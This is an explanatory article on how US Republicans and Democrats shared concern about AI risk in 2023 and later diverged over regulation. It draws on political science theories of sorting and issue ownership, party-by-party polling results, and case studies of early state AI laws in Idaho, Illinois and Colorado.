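# AI risk and the US parties: shared concern in 2023 and partisan sorting since

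## How political issues become partisan, and where AI stood in early 2023

Artificial intelligence became a national political issue in the United States in 2023, and at first the two major parties did not divide over its dangers. Large shares of Republican and Democratic voters told pollsters that AI worried them, and members of Congress from both parties held hearings and drafted bills together. These worries included catastrophic AI risk (mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI) and nearer harms such as bias, fraud and job loss, and many polls do not separate the two. From 2024 on, Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about what government should do about AI, though both remained worried about it.

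Political scientists have long studied how issues become partisan. Their terms are useful here because newspapers use "polarized" for several different situations, and AI has been in only some of them.

### Polarization, sorting and salience

The political scientist Morris Fiorina described polarization as "the grouping of opinion around two extremes" in Stanford News' *Politicians more polarized than voters, Stanford political scientist finds*. In this sense, polarization describes a whole population, regardless of party. Partisan polarization is a wide and consistent difference between the positions of two parties, among their politicians, their voters or both. The simplest measure among voters is the party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a question.

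Partisan sorting happens when people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. It can widen the gap between the parties even if no one becomes more extreme and the spread of views in the population does not change. Fiorina and Abrams (2008), in *Political Polarization in the American Public*, describe it as a rising correlation between policy views and party identification.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 voters whether companies should need a federal license to build the most powerful AI models, and asks again two years later.

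| Group | In favor, first poll | In favor, second poll |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Democrats | 240 (60%) | 320 (80%) |
| 400 Republicans | 200 (50%) | 120 (30%) |
| 200 independents | 110 (55%) | 110 (55%) |
| All 1,000 voters | 550 (55%) | 550 (55%) |
| Party gap | 10 points | 50 points |

National opinion has not changed, yet the party gap has grown fivefold. Two different processes could produce this table. In one, 80 Democrats came to favor licensing and 80 Republicans came to oppose it. In the other, nobody changed their mind about AI, but 80 Republicans who favored licensing became Democrats and 80 Democrats who opposed it became Republicans. Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, reports that the first is more common in the evidence so far, though at least one study of abortion found the reverse. He adds a third process, in which older voters die and younger ones with more consistent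 views replace them. That takes decades, so it can explain very little about AI between 2023 and 2026.

Opinion can also polarize without the parties becoming better sorted. Fiorina imagines an electorate in which every moderate moves to one end or the other while each party keeps a dissenting wing of 30 percent.

Politicians and voters also have to be considered separately. In Congress, Fiorina finds both processes at work: conservative southern Democrats and liberal northeastern Republicans lost their seats to the other party, and more extreme members replaced moderate ones. Among the public, he finds mostly sorting, and even that is incomplete. His main example is abortion. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, respondents say whether a woman should be able to obtain a legal abortion in each of six circumstances. For about forty years, the average American has approved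 in about four of them. By the end of his series, Democrats approved in about 4.5 on average and Republicans in about 3.5, while the 2012 party platforms amounted to Democrats approving in all six and Republicans in none.

Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All*, disputed this picture of a calm public. He replied that Fiorina's view is far from the consensus, and that several scholars have documented growing polarization in the electorate itself, closely connected to polarization among politicians. In his notes, Fiorina cites one analysis in which sorting and polarization mattered about equally by 2008. The dispute is partly about how much each process matters. A single yes-or-no poll question cannot settle it, because a person who moves from mild to fierce support gives the same answer both times. A widening party gap on AI is therefore good evidence of sorting but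 weak evidence that Americans as a whole have moved to extremes.

Salience is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is very worrying and then vote entirely on the price of groceries. Low salience also helps explain why people stay in a party they disagree with. Fiorina notes that in 2012 about one in five strong Republicans thought abortion should always be a woman's personal choice, and most Americans care much less about abortion than activists do.

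### How a new issue acquires party positions

Most policy questions never become partisan. They interest specialists and the people directly affected, and officials deal with them without much public notice. In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) describe how a few issues do become partisan, using racial desegregation as their case. Politicians first take distinct positions. Voters then have to notice that the parties differ and care enough about the difference to like one party more or the other less. Party loyalties and opinions on the issue realign only after that.

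Their evidence covers both votes in Congress and voters' attitudes. In 1945 Republicans in Congress were more liberal on race than Democrats. That began to change after the 1958 elections, and by 1980 the parties' positions had reversed. The public was slow to notice. In 1960, when interviewers asked which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans and about 56% saw no difference. The public came to see a clear difference only shortly before the 1964 election, and after that election how much people liked each party began to correlate with their racial views.

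Elite cues connect the first step to the second. An elite cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about what position to take, such as a speech, a platform plank or a vote in which nearly all the party's members go the same way. Few people have time to study licensing rules for AI models, and adopting a trusted leader's position takes much less effort. But Carmines and Stimson point out that the public ignores most cues. They claim only that leaders move first, and they don't say whether leaders or voters matter more in the end. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue that where leaders have sent no opposing cues, opinion follows patterns other than the familiar partisan one, so a poll taken at that stage is a poor guide to how the parties' voters will line up later.

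One reason leaders take opposing positions may be the influence of organized groups. Some political scientists regard these groups, rather than voters or candidates, as the key actors in American parties. As Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* summarizes the theory, few voters can judge a party by its policy promises, so groups with intense demands cooperate to nominate candidates who will meet those demands. *How Does Party Position Change Happen* (Karol 2023) describes how this works over time. A few politicians form ties with a new group. Its members begin to support their party, which gives more of the party's politicians a reason to court them. Eventually, a politician who refuses risks a primary challenge.

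State efforts to reform abortion law in the 1960s did not divide the parties, and many of the reformers were Republicans. Abortion became partisan as the religious right allied with the Republican Party and feminists gained influence among Democrats, which left less room for dissent in both parties. The same alliances kept Republican politicians opposed to gay rights even as their own voters became more supportive. Karol cites surveys in which 55% of Republican identifiers supported same-sex marriage, yet in December 2022 House Republicans voted against protecting it by 169 to 39.

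Carmines and Stimson argue that a party's position changes mainly as new members of Congress replace old ones, because sitting members fear looking unprincipled if they switch. But Karol finds that sitting members switch a good deal. If he is right, an issue can become partisan within one or two Congresses rather than over a generation. In an earlier book, Karol also describes "groupless" issues, on which no part of a party's coalition has a strong stake and politicians are free to experiment. Catastrophic AI risk in early 2023 fits that description fairly well.

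A new issue can also become partisan more directly, by becoming part of a dispute the parties already have. Republicans and Democrats have disagreed for generations about the size of government and the regulation of business. A debate about whether a federal agency should license AI developers fits into that dispute, while a debate about whether machines might escape human control has no obvious place in it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) identify this kind of attachment as one trigger of party conflict over AI. They found state legislators who shared a concern about AI's risks but split over formal regulation.

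### Issue ownership

Parties can also compete over an issue even when everyone wants the same outcome. Issue ownership is the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other on an issue. Pollsters measure it by asking which party would better handle issues such as taxes or crime. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan counts more than 6,000 such questions in national surveys over four decades. Americans have consistently preferred Republicans on taxes and Democrats on health care.

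Egan tests three explanations for the habit. He rejects the first two, that voters prefer the owning party's policies and that they have seen it get better results. He finds that parties own the issues they put first when in power, by passing major laws and spending money on them. He limits the idea to "consensus issues", such as clean air, on which most people share the goal. On abortion or guns there is no common goal, so a party cannot improve its standing with everyone by caring more.

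Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a consensus issue, and by Egan's account a party could have come to own it by making it a priority. Neither had done so by 2023, and neither clearly owned the issue three years later. In April 2026, 51% of registered voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. A month earlier, The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News survey in which voters trusted neither party to handle the issue adequately. Issue ownership may also matter less than it once did. Political scientists writing for a London School of Economics blog, LSE (2022), found that party loyalty now affects people's votes more than issue ownership does, except among independents.

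### Danger, regulation and trust

People who talk about "views on AI risk" often conflate three questions: whether AI is dangerous, whether government should regulate it, and whether they trust the regulators. A voter can answer yes to one and no to another. Someone may believe that advanced AI could kill millions and still oppose a new federal agency, because she expects the largest companies to capture it or expects paperwork to slow American firms while China moves ahead. Another voter may think the danger is exaggerated but want strict rules to protect jobs.

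Even before ChatGPT, more Americans wanted AI managed carefully than trusted the federal government to manage it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. About 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management, but only 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage them, compared with 41% for tech companies. Respondents rated failures of critical AI systems that would kill at least a tenth of humanity among the least likely of 13 problems, but still considered them more than somewhat important to manage. Concern of this kind is broad but fairly shallow, and a politician could not have learned much from it about which laws voters would accept.

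The same distinction explains an otherwise odd result from the Pew Research Center. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025) reports that by 2025 the two parties' supporters were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, but differed widely in their trust in the United States to regulate it. A poll that asked only about concern would have suggested that the parties agreed. Answers to the trust question may change with the president even when nobody's view of AI does, since "the United States" as a regulator means in practice whichever administration holds office. The concern question was also about AI in daily life, which is a different matter from concern about extinction.

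How strict regulation should be and who should write it are separate questions. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reported that 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead. Only 15% of each party preferred the states, and 37% of Republicans were not sure. With a nine-point gap and that many Republicans unsure, the parties were much less divided on this question than on abortion.

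### Early 2023

Officials were working on AI before it drew wide public attention. House members founded an AI caucus in 2017, and senators founded one in 2019. Jacobson and her colleagues cite a count of nearly 150 AI bills introduced in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. The issue became more salient after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could use, on November 30, 2022. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signers included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the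 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable models.

In early 2023, Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, Democrats held the Senate 51 to 49 counting the independents aligned with them, and Republicans had just narrowly taken the House, so no AI bill could become law without votes from both parties. Neither party had a position on catastrophic AI risk. The Republican platform dated from 2016 and the Democratic one from 2020, before most Democratic voters had used a chatbot. No large bloc in either coalition had made its support depend on the issue. AI risk could still easily revive the parties' old dispute over regulation, because the signers of the March letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop on their own.

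## What voters of each party told pollsters in 2023

Polls from 2023 come close to measuring what Republicans and Democrats thought about AI before their leaders gave them cues. Majorities of both parties told pollsters that AI might endanger humanity, and in most polls majorities of both wanted the government to regulate it. But Republicans tended to be more worried about AI, while Democrats tended to be more eager for the government to act.

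### Danger to humanity

Ipsos polled 4,415 adults online for Reuters from May 9 to 15, finishing the day before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate panel to regulate his industry. According to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Seventy percent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, as did 60% of Biden voters. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) gives Ipsos's fuller wording, that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future".

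In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believe AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The margin of error was 3.3 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the three-point difference could easily be chance. But the question asked how concerned people were. According to AI Impacts, 24% of voters were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, which add up to AIPI's overall figure of 76%. Without the "somewhat" group, it would be 43%.

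YouGov also ran its own poll from June 1 to 5, just after the Center for AI Safety released its statement calling extinction risk a global priority. The poll quoted the statement word for word to 2,000 adult citizens. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), 55% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed with it, and 26% of each party agreed strongly. About a quarter of each party weren't sure.

When YouGov divided the same answers by 2020 vote, 61% of Biden voters and 56% of Trump voters agreed, the reverse of the gap Reuters had reported three weeks earlier. One possible reason is that the statement calls for action as well as describing a danger. When YouGov asked about AI's overall effect on society, with no call for action, 40% of Republicans considered the effect negative, compared with 29% of Democrats.

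### The party gap in Pew's surveys

The Pew Research Center's two surveys from that summer are the best evidence on how the parties differed, because both are large and Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of residential addresses. From July 31 to August 6, Pew asked 11,201 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 52% were more concerned, up 14 points since December 2022, while 10% were more excited and 36% felt an equal mix. Republicans were more likely to be concerned than Democrats by 13 points, with 59% of Republicans more concerned than excited, according to Mahoning Matters, and 46% of Democrats, according to Bishop. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as part of that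 party.

In its other survey, conducted from July 17 to 23, Pew asked the 3,813 respondents who had heard of ChatGPT, "As chatbots like ChatGPT become more widespread, which is your greater concern?" They could answer that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots' use or that it would not go far enough. About two-thirds chose "not far enough", including 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, a gap of 16 points (Pew Research Center, 2023). A quarter of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were more concerned that the government would go too far (Governing, 2023).

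Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, because with this many respondents the sampling error on the difference between the parties is roughly four points or less. Averaging the two answers into a single score for "concern about AI" would hide both gaps. Republicans would score 59 and Democrats 60.5, so the parties would appear to agree even though they differed by more than ten points on each question.

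Some Democrats also seem to have wanted rules for AI without disliking it. The two surveys had different respondents, but if the Democrats in both held similar views, at least 29% of Democrats (75 minus 46) feared too little regulation without being more concerned than excited about AI.

Both differences predated ChatGPT. Bishop notes that Republicans were already the more concerned party in 2021. On regulation, AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* cites 2022 Pew data in which 69% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans thought the government would not go far enough in regulating driverless vehicles. For police use of facial recognition, the shares were 62% and 40%. These gaps of 30 and 22 points are wider than the 16-point gap on chatbots, so Republicans in 2023 were more open to regulating chatbots than one might have guessed from their views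 on earlier uses of AI.

### Regulation and regulators

Agreement between the parties on AI regulation depended a good deal on how specifically pollsters described the regulation. In late May, YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,500 adult citizens for *The Economist* and found that 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI somewhat or heavily. In late April, Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters by telephone how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI, and 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans answered "very" or "somewhat".

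The same Fox interviewers asked how much confidence people had in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. Half of Democrats had a great deal or some confidence, compared with 31% of Republicans. Since 71% of Republicans considered federal regulation important, at least 40% of Republicans considered it important without having much confidence that the government would do it well.

Republican support for regulating AI was weakest when a pollster asked about creating a new agency. Monmouth University's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023) reports a January telephone poll that asked 805 adults whether they favored a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Support was 70% among Democrats, 56% among independents and 36% among Republicans. The 34-point gap between the parties is the widest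 that any of these polls found on regulating AI, and the Republican result is the clearest exception to the finding that majorities of both parties wanted regulation. The sample included only about 220 Republicans, so the margin of error for their answer was around 11 points, but even the top of that range is short of a majority.

By September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported having a federal agency regulate AI, according to an SSRS poll of 1,006 adults that did not mention the FDA (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity*, 2023). Republicans may have warmed to the idea after months of news about AI. The comparison with the FDA in Monmouth's January question may also have put some of them off, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In April, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults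 almost the same question, including the FDA comparison, and estimated that 70% of Americans would say yes, compared with Monmouth's 55%. Democrats were again more favorable than Republicans.

Republicans were wary of big technology companies as well as regulators. In the Vanderbilt poll, 76% of each party thought big technology companies had too much power over AI, and 67% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats would have supported breaking up the big AI companies. Republicans were also at least as willing as Democrats to pause development. In YouGov's June poll, 63% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause, and suggested that people may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. If that's right, the parties disagreed mainly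 about the government's role, and much less about whether anyone should restrain AI.

The parties were often close on narrower harms. Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI* cites a January 2023 YouGov poll in which 67% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported requiring companies to audit their algorithms for bias and discrimination. In October, the University of Chicago and the Associated Press-NORC Center surveyed 1,017 adults about AI in the coming presidential election. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reports that 58% expected or feared AI would increase false information and 66% favored a federal ban on false or misleading AI-generated images in political ads. It describes support for such measures as bipartisan.

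The table orders the main party splits from the largest Democratic lead to the largest Republican lead. Reuters' figures are for Trump and Biden voters.

| Poll, 2023 | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | Favor an FDA-style agency for AI | 36% | 70% | Democrats +34 |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September | Support a federal agency for AI | 54% | 76% | Democrats +22 |
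| Fox News, April | Confident in government to regulate AI properly | 31% | 50% | Democrats +19 |
| Pew Research Center, July | Government will not go far enough on chatbots | 59% | 75% | Democrats +16 |
| Fox News, April | Federal regulation is important | 71% | 82% | Democrats +11 |
| YouGov, May | Regulate AI somewhat or heavily | 73% | 79% | Democrats +6 |
| YouGov, June | Extinction risk should be a global priority | 54% | 55% | Democrats +1 |
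| AIPI, July | Concerned about a threat to human existence | 78% | 75% | Republicans +3 |
| Reuters, May | AI poses risks to humanity | 70% | 60% | Republicans +10 |
| YouGov, June | Support a six-month pause | 63% | 53% | Republicans +10 |
| YouGov, June | AI's effect on society is negative | 40% | 29% | Republicans +11 |
| Pew data in Bishop, August | More concerned than excited | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |

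### Wording, sponsors and samples

These percentages depend partly on how the question was worded. In early April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one out of fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The question gave no argument against the idea, and 69% supported a pause. YouGov then tested three versions of the question, and Rethink Priorities reports that support in that follow-up was 58% to 61%. Support was 51% in Rethink Priorities' own version, which mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed.

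People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers, especially if they haven't thought about it before, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Reuters' 61% comes from an agree/disagree question, and so do all the results on the extinction statement. AI Impacts lists agreement with that statement at 55% among YouGov's respondents in early June, 59% among Rethink Priorities' at about the same time, and 70% among AIPI's in July. AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults, and its many other questions about the dangers of AI may have primed them.

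Numerical answers were even less reliable. In March, the polling firm Public First asked people to choose from six probabilities that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Very few people can have had a settled estimate in mind. Rethink Priorities worried that some of its questions might be prompting "pseudo-opinions", views people form on the spot because someone has asked.

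The answers a poll offers can also affect its results. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that AIPI found 56% in support of a federal agency, 14% opposed and 30% unsure. Monmouth, which recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it, found 55% in support and 41% opposed. Support was nearly the same in both polls, but opposition was almost three times as high in Monmouth's. Many of the people who told Monmouth they opposed an agency might have said they were unsure if the interviewer had offered that answer.

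AIPI describes its mission as channeling Americans' feelings about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its July press release is careless in places. It gives the share who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in the opening and 86% in the list of findings. It also contrasts 72% who want to slow AI down with 8% who want to speed it up, but AI Impacts lists those numbers under two separate questions, with results of 72% to 12% and 82% to 8%. In a September poll, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, AIPI asked 1,118 voters whether to focus on powerful unknown threats or on weaker, known, near-term ones. Voters preferred the powerful ones by 46% to 22%, but the word "weaker" makes the near-term threats an unattractive choice.

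These faults probably raised AIPI's overall numbers. They matter less for the comparison between parties, because a leading question distorts the party gap only if it moves one party more than the other. YouGov's own June poll, which no advocacy group commissioned, also found almost no difference between the parties on extinction.

YouGov and Rethink Priorities surveyed people who had signed up to take online polls. Both weighted their results to match the population, but weighting cannot fully correct for unmeasured differences between volunteers and everyone else, such as comfort with technology. The broad pattern does not depend on these panels, because Pew's random sample supports both parts of it and the telephone polls by Fox and Monmouth support the part about regulation. The narrower finding, that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about human extinction, depends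 on YouGov's online polls.

Low familiarity with AI could have made the parties look more alike than they were. In AP-NORC's October poll, 54% of adults had not read or heard much about AI. Suppose that half of each party have opinions about a proposal, with 70% of those Democrats and 40% of those Republicans supporting it, and that the other half answer at random, splitting evenly. The pollster would then find 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in favor, a gap of 15 points instead of the 30 among people with opinions. But unfamiliarity can't have hidden every difference, since Monmouth found its 34-point gap in January, when only 35% of Americans had heard a lot about recent developments in AI. Few respondents can have studied the case for an AI agency, but most already had views about federal agencies.

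### Worry without priority

In YouGov's large April survey, 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or on society, and an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years.

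AI did even worse when compared with other threats. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five, plus "some other cause". Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the named threats with 4%, behind an asteroid impact and a pandemic. Republicans chose AI somewhat more often than Democrats, by 6% to 3%, partly because fewer of them chose climate change. When Fox News asked voters in May how concerned they were about 16 issues, AI came 13th, according to AI Impacts. In the Reuters poll, 82% of people were worried about a recession and 77% wanted more police funding to fight crime. AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues, because its effects had so far been only moderate.

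Because voters gave AI so little priority and the parties differed little on its danger, politicians in either party could talk about that danger without offending many of their own voters. Passing a law would not necessarily win them votes, though, and voters in the two parties might stop agreeing once party leaders took sides. The parties also did not necessarily want the same law, since Democrats and Republicans could be equally afraid of AI and still differ by 34 points on a new agency.

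The Vanderbilt poll came closest to testing whether agreement would hold up against a counterargument. When SSRS first asked about creating a team of government experts to help federal agencies use AI and apply existing laws to it, 86% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported the idea. In the next question, respondents heard that some people opposed such a team because government was already "too big and bloated" and should hire private contractors instead, while others thought contractors charged high fees and served their own interests. Asked which view was closer to their own, 82% of Democrats still preferred government experts, but only 44% of Republicans did. The party gap grew from 21 points to 38. The two questions are not strictly comparable, because only the second offered contractors as an alternative. Even so, Republican support fell from a majority to a minority when the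 question included a familiar complaint about big government, although it also included a reply and did not attribute the complaint to any Republican leader.

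## State and local officials before 2024: shared worry, different remedies

State and local officials had to deal with AI before most voters had thought much about it. Two research teams surveyed these officials between late 2021 and mid-2023. Officials from both parties worried about AI, but Democrats were more willing to have government regulate it, a pattern similar to the one in 2023 polls of the public. Votes on the first state AI laws show when that difference mattered.

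### The survey of state legislators

In December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to complete an online survey. By early 2022, 129 legislative offices in 44 states had responded, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, so the overall results lean somewhat toward Republican views.

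Among legislators, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over one saying the risks would not be too difficult to address. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. Seventy percent of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted a data privacy law.

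Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about what regulating AI should involve. Among Democrats, 67% thought governments needed to regulate AI formally, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans (53%) preferred governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal regulation, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. The lack of a party difference on whether to start regulating now suggests that about 65% of Republicans wanted to. If so, at least a quarter of Republicans wanted regulation to begin but didn't want it to be formal. Support for increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

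These figures are imprecise because they come from only about 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats. The 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so it is very likely real but could be as small as 12. The apparent agreement on social and ethical risks is also uncertain, since the survey found a six-point gap but the data are compatible with a true Democratic lead of 20 points. Legislators who answer an emailed survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

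Legislators' worries also depended on how AI would be used. The parties differed by five points or less on whether the risks outweigh the benefits for self-driving cars and for online recommendations. But 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweigh the benefits for police use of AI, and 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so for autonomous weapons.

### Four triggers of partisanship

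Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators voted. State legislatures enacted 19 AI measures between 2019 and 2022, most of which promoted AI, set up commissions to study it or built states' expertise. Six regulated it. The researchers examined five of these six, leaving out an Alabama law because they could not get enough of its records.

| Law | Main requirement | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|
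| Idaho, 2019 | Makers of algorithms used in bail decisions must open their data and records to the public | Unanimous support in the final votes |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must get applicants' consent before AI reviews their video interviews | Broad support |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group opposed |
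| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their algorithms for unfair discrimination | Nearly all opposed |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools must pause purchases of facial recognition systems | Divided |

The researchers looked for four "partisan triggers", features of a bill or a debate that can bring out party differences:

- How supporters define the problem. The complaint that nobody can see inside an algorithm is fairly new to both parties, but a complaint about racial bias revives an old argument between them.
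- Which policy tool the bill uses. A duty to notify people costs businesses little, while reporting duties, bans and new agencies raise the familiar question of how much government should do.
- Who takes part. Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average.
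- Which existing policy field the bill falls into. Political scientists call such a field a subsystem. It has regular participants, usual ways of describing problems and favored solutions. An AI bill that falls into insurance regulation or criminal justice can inherit the party conflict there.

### From a unanimous vote to a party-line vote

Idaho's law concerns pretrial risk assessment tools, algorithms that help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the original bill, which required evidence that the tools were free from bias. At the committee hearing, supporters warned of racial bias, and Representative Hartgen denied that it existed. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys said that bias in algorithms was a theoretical problem, while cash bail was a real one. The committee narrowly advanced the bill.

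Chaney then shifted his focus and moved the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the original text with a requirement that the tools be transparent. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) explains that the final law gives the public access to the data behind each tool, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and prevents companies from withholding this information as a trade secret. Idaho Legislature records show that the House passed the bill 66–2, with Hartgen in favor. The Senate amended it again and passed it 33–0, and the House approved the final version 60–0, with ten members absent.

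Groups with very different politics supported the bill for different reasons. The ACLU of Idaho backed it in *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) as a restriction on racially biased algorithms, but wanted amendments. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that rates bills, gave it a positive score on a question about government transparency (Haunschild, *House Bill 118*, 2019). The bail industry also wanted the bill, because the algorithms make it easier for courts to release defendants without bail, and bail insurers lose business when they do. Jeff Clayton, the head of the insurers' trade association, helped draft and amend it. Republicans who usually listen to business were therefore hearing from an established industry that wanted regulation.

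The two Illinois laws show that legislators can meet opposition when they return to an issue with a stricter requirement. The 2019 bill required only notice and consent. It passed a House committee without debate, and representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support. Two years later, legislators added a duty to report applicants' race and ethnicity to a state department. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended this as "dipping our toe in the water", since it involved no fee, application or certification. Other legislators considered it an unacceptable burden on small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no. The stricter requirement may not fully explain the opposition, because the problem legislators were addressing had also changed from privacy to racial bias.

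Some of the agreement in 2019 may have been shallow from the start. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notification alone might fail to prevent discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may accept the same rule because it helps them fend off a stronger one. Roll-call votes alone can't distinguish this "pseudo-consensus", as they call it, from agreement on long-term aims.

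The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) requires insurers that use outside consumer data and algorithms to disclose their data sources, assess whether using them leads to unfair discrimination, and keep monitoring the results. Jacobson and colleagues describe this as self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement. That slightly understates the law, because the state's insurance commissioner may investigate insurers' use of algorithms and use the information they submit in legal action.

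Supporters of the bill focused on race. Kuwik (2021), in *Restrict Insurers' Use of External Consumer Data*, testified that Black adults are more than twice as likely as white adults to be denied traditional forms of credit, and that the costlier loans they turn to can damage their credit scores. Kelly Campbell, an insurance lobbyist, objected that unfair discrimination by insurers was already illegal (The Colorado Sun, 2021). The insurance commissioner said his department lacked the resources to audit insurers' algorithms. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

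All 25 of the bill's sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2021). The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2021) records a 4–3 vote in a Senate committee, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against. Jacobson and colleagues describe the bill's passage as a party-line vote. The House result of 41–23 fits that description, because Democrats held 41 seats. But the Senate passed the bill 21–14 when Democrats held only 20 seats, so at least one Republican must have voted for it.

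Idaho's bill, which won a unanimous vote, and Colorado's, which split legislators nearly along party lines, differed in almost every other respect too. Chaney, the Idaho bill's Republican sponsor, dropped the claim about racial bias. His bill regulated tools that courts use, an established industry wanted it, and Republicans dominated the legislature. In Colorado, supporters made racial bias their main argument for regulating private businesses. Another established industry fought that bill, but Democrats could pass it without any Republican votes.

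Colorado's facial recognition law is a better comparison, because Democrats still controlled the legislature when it passed a year later. It was arguably the strictest of the five laws, yet it won the support of some Republicans who had vocally opposed the insurance bill. So neither Democratic control nor a strict policy tool is enough to produce a party-line vote. This time racial discrimination was only one of several concerns, and the bill restricted government agencies. Six academics supported it. Police organizations, whose members would use the technology, disagreed among themselves, and the only witnesses against the bill were from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Any of these differences might have mattered, and five laws are too few to show which ones did.

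### Subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues argue that people who promote AI bills can avoid some party conflict by "subsystem shopping", which means attaching a new issue to whichever policy field offers the most favorable politics. In the older idea of venue shopping, advocates instead choose the institution that will decide, such as a court or a particular committee.

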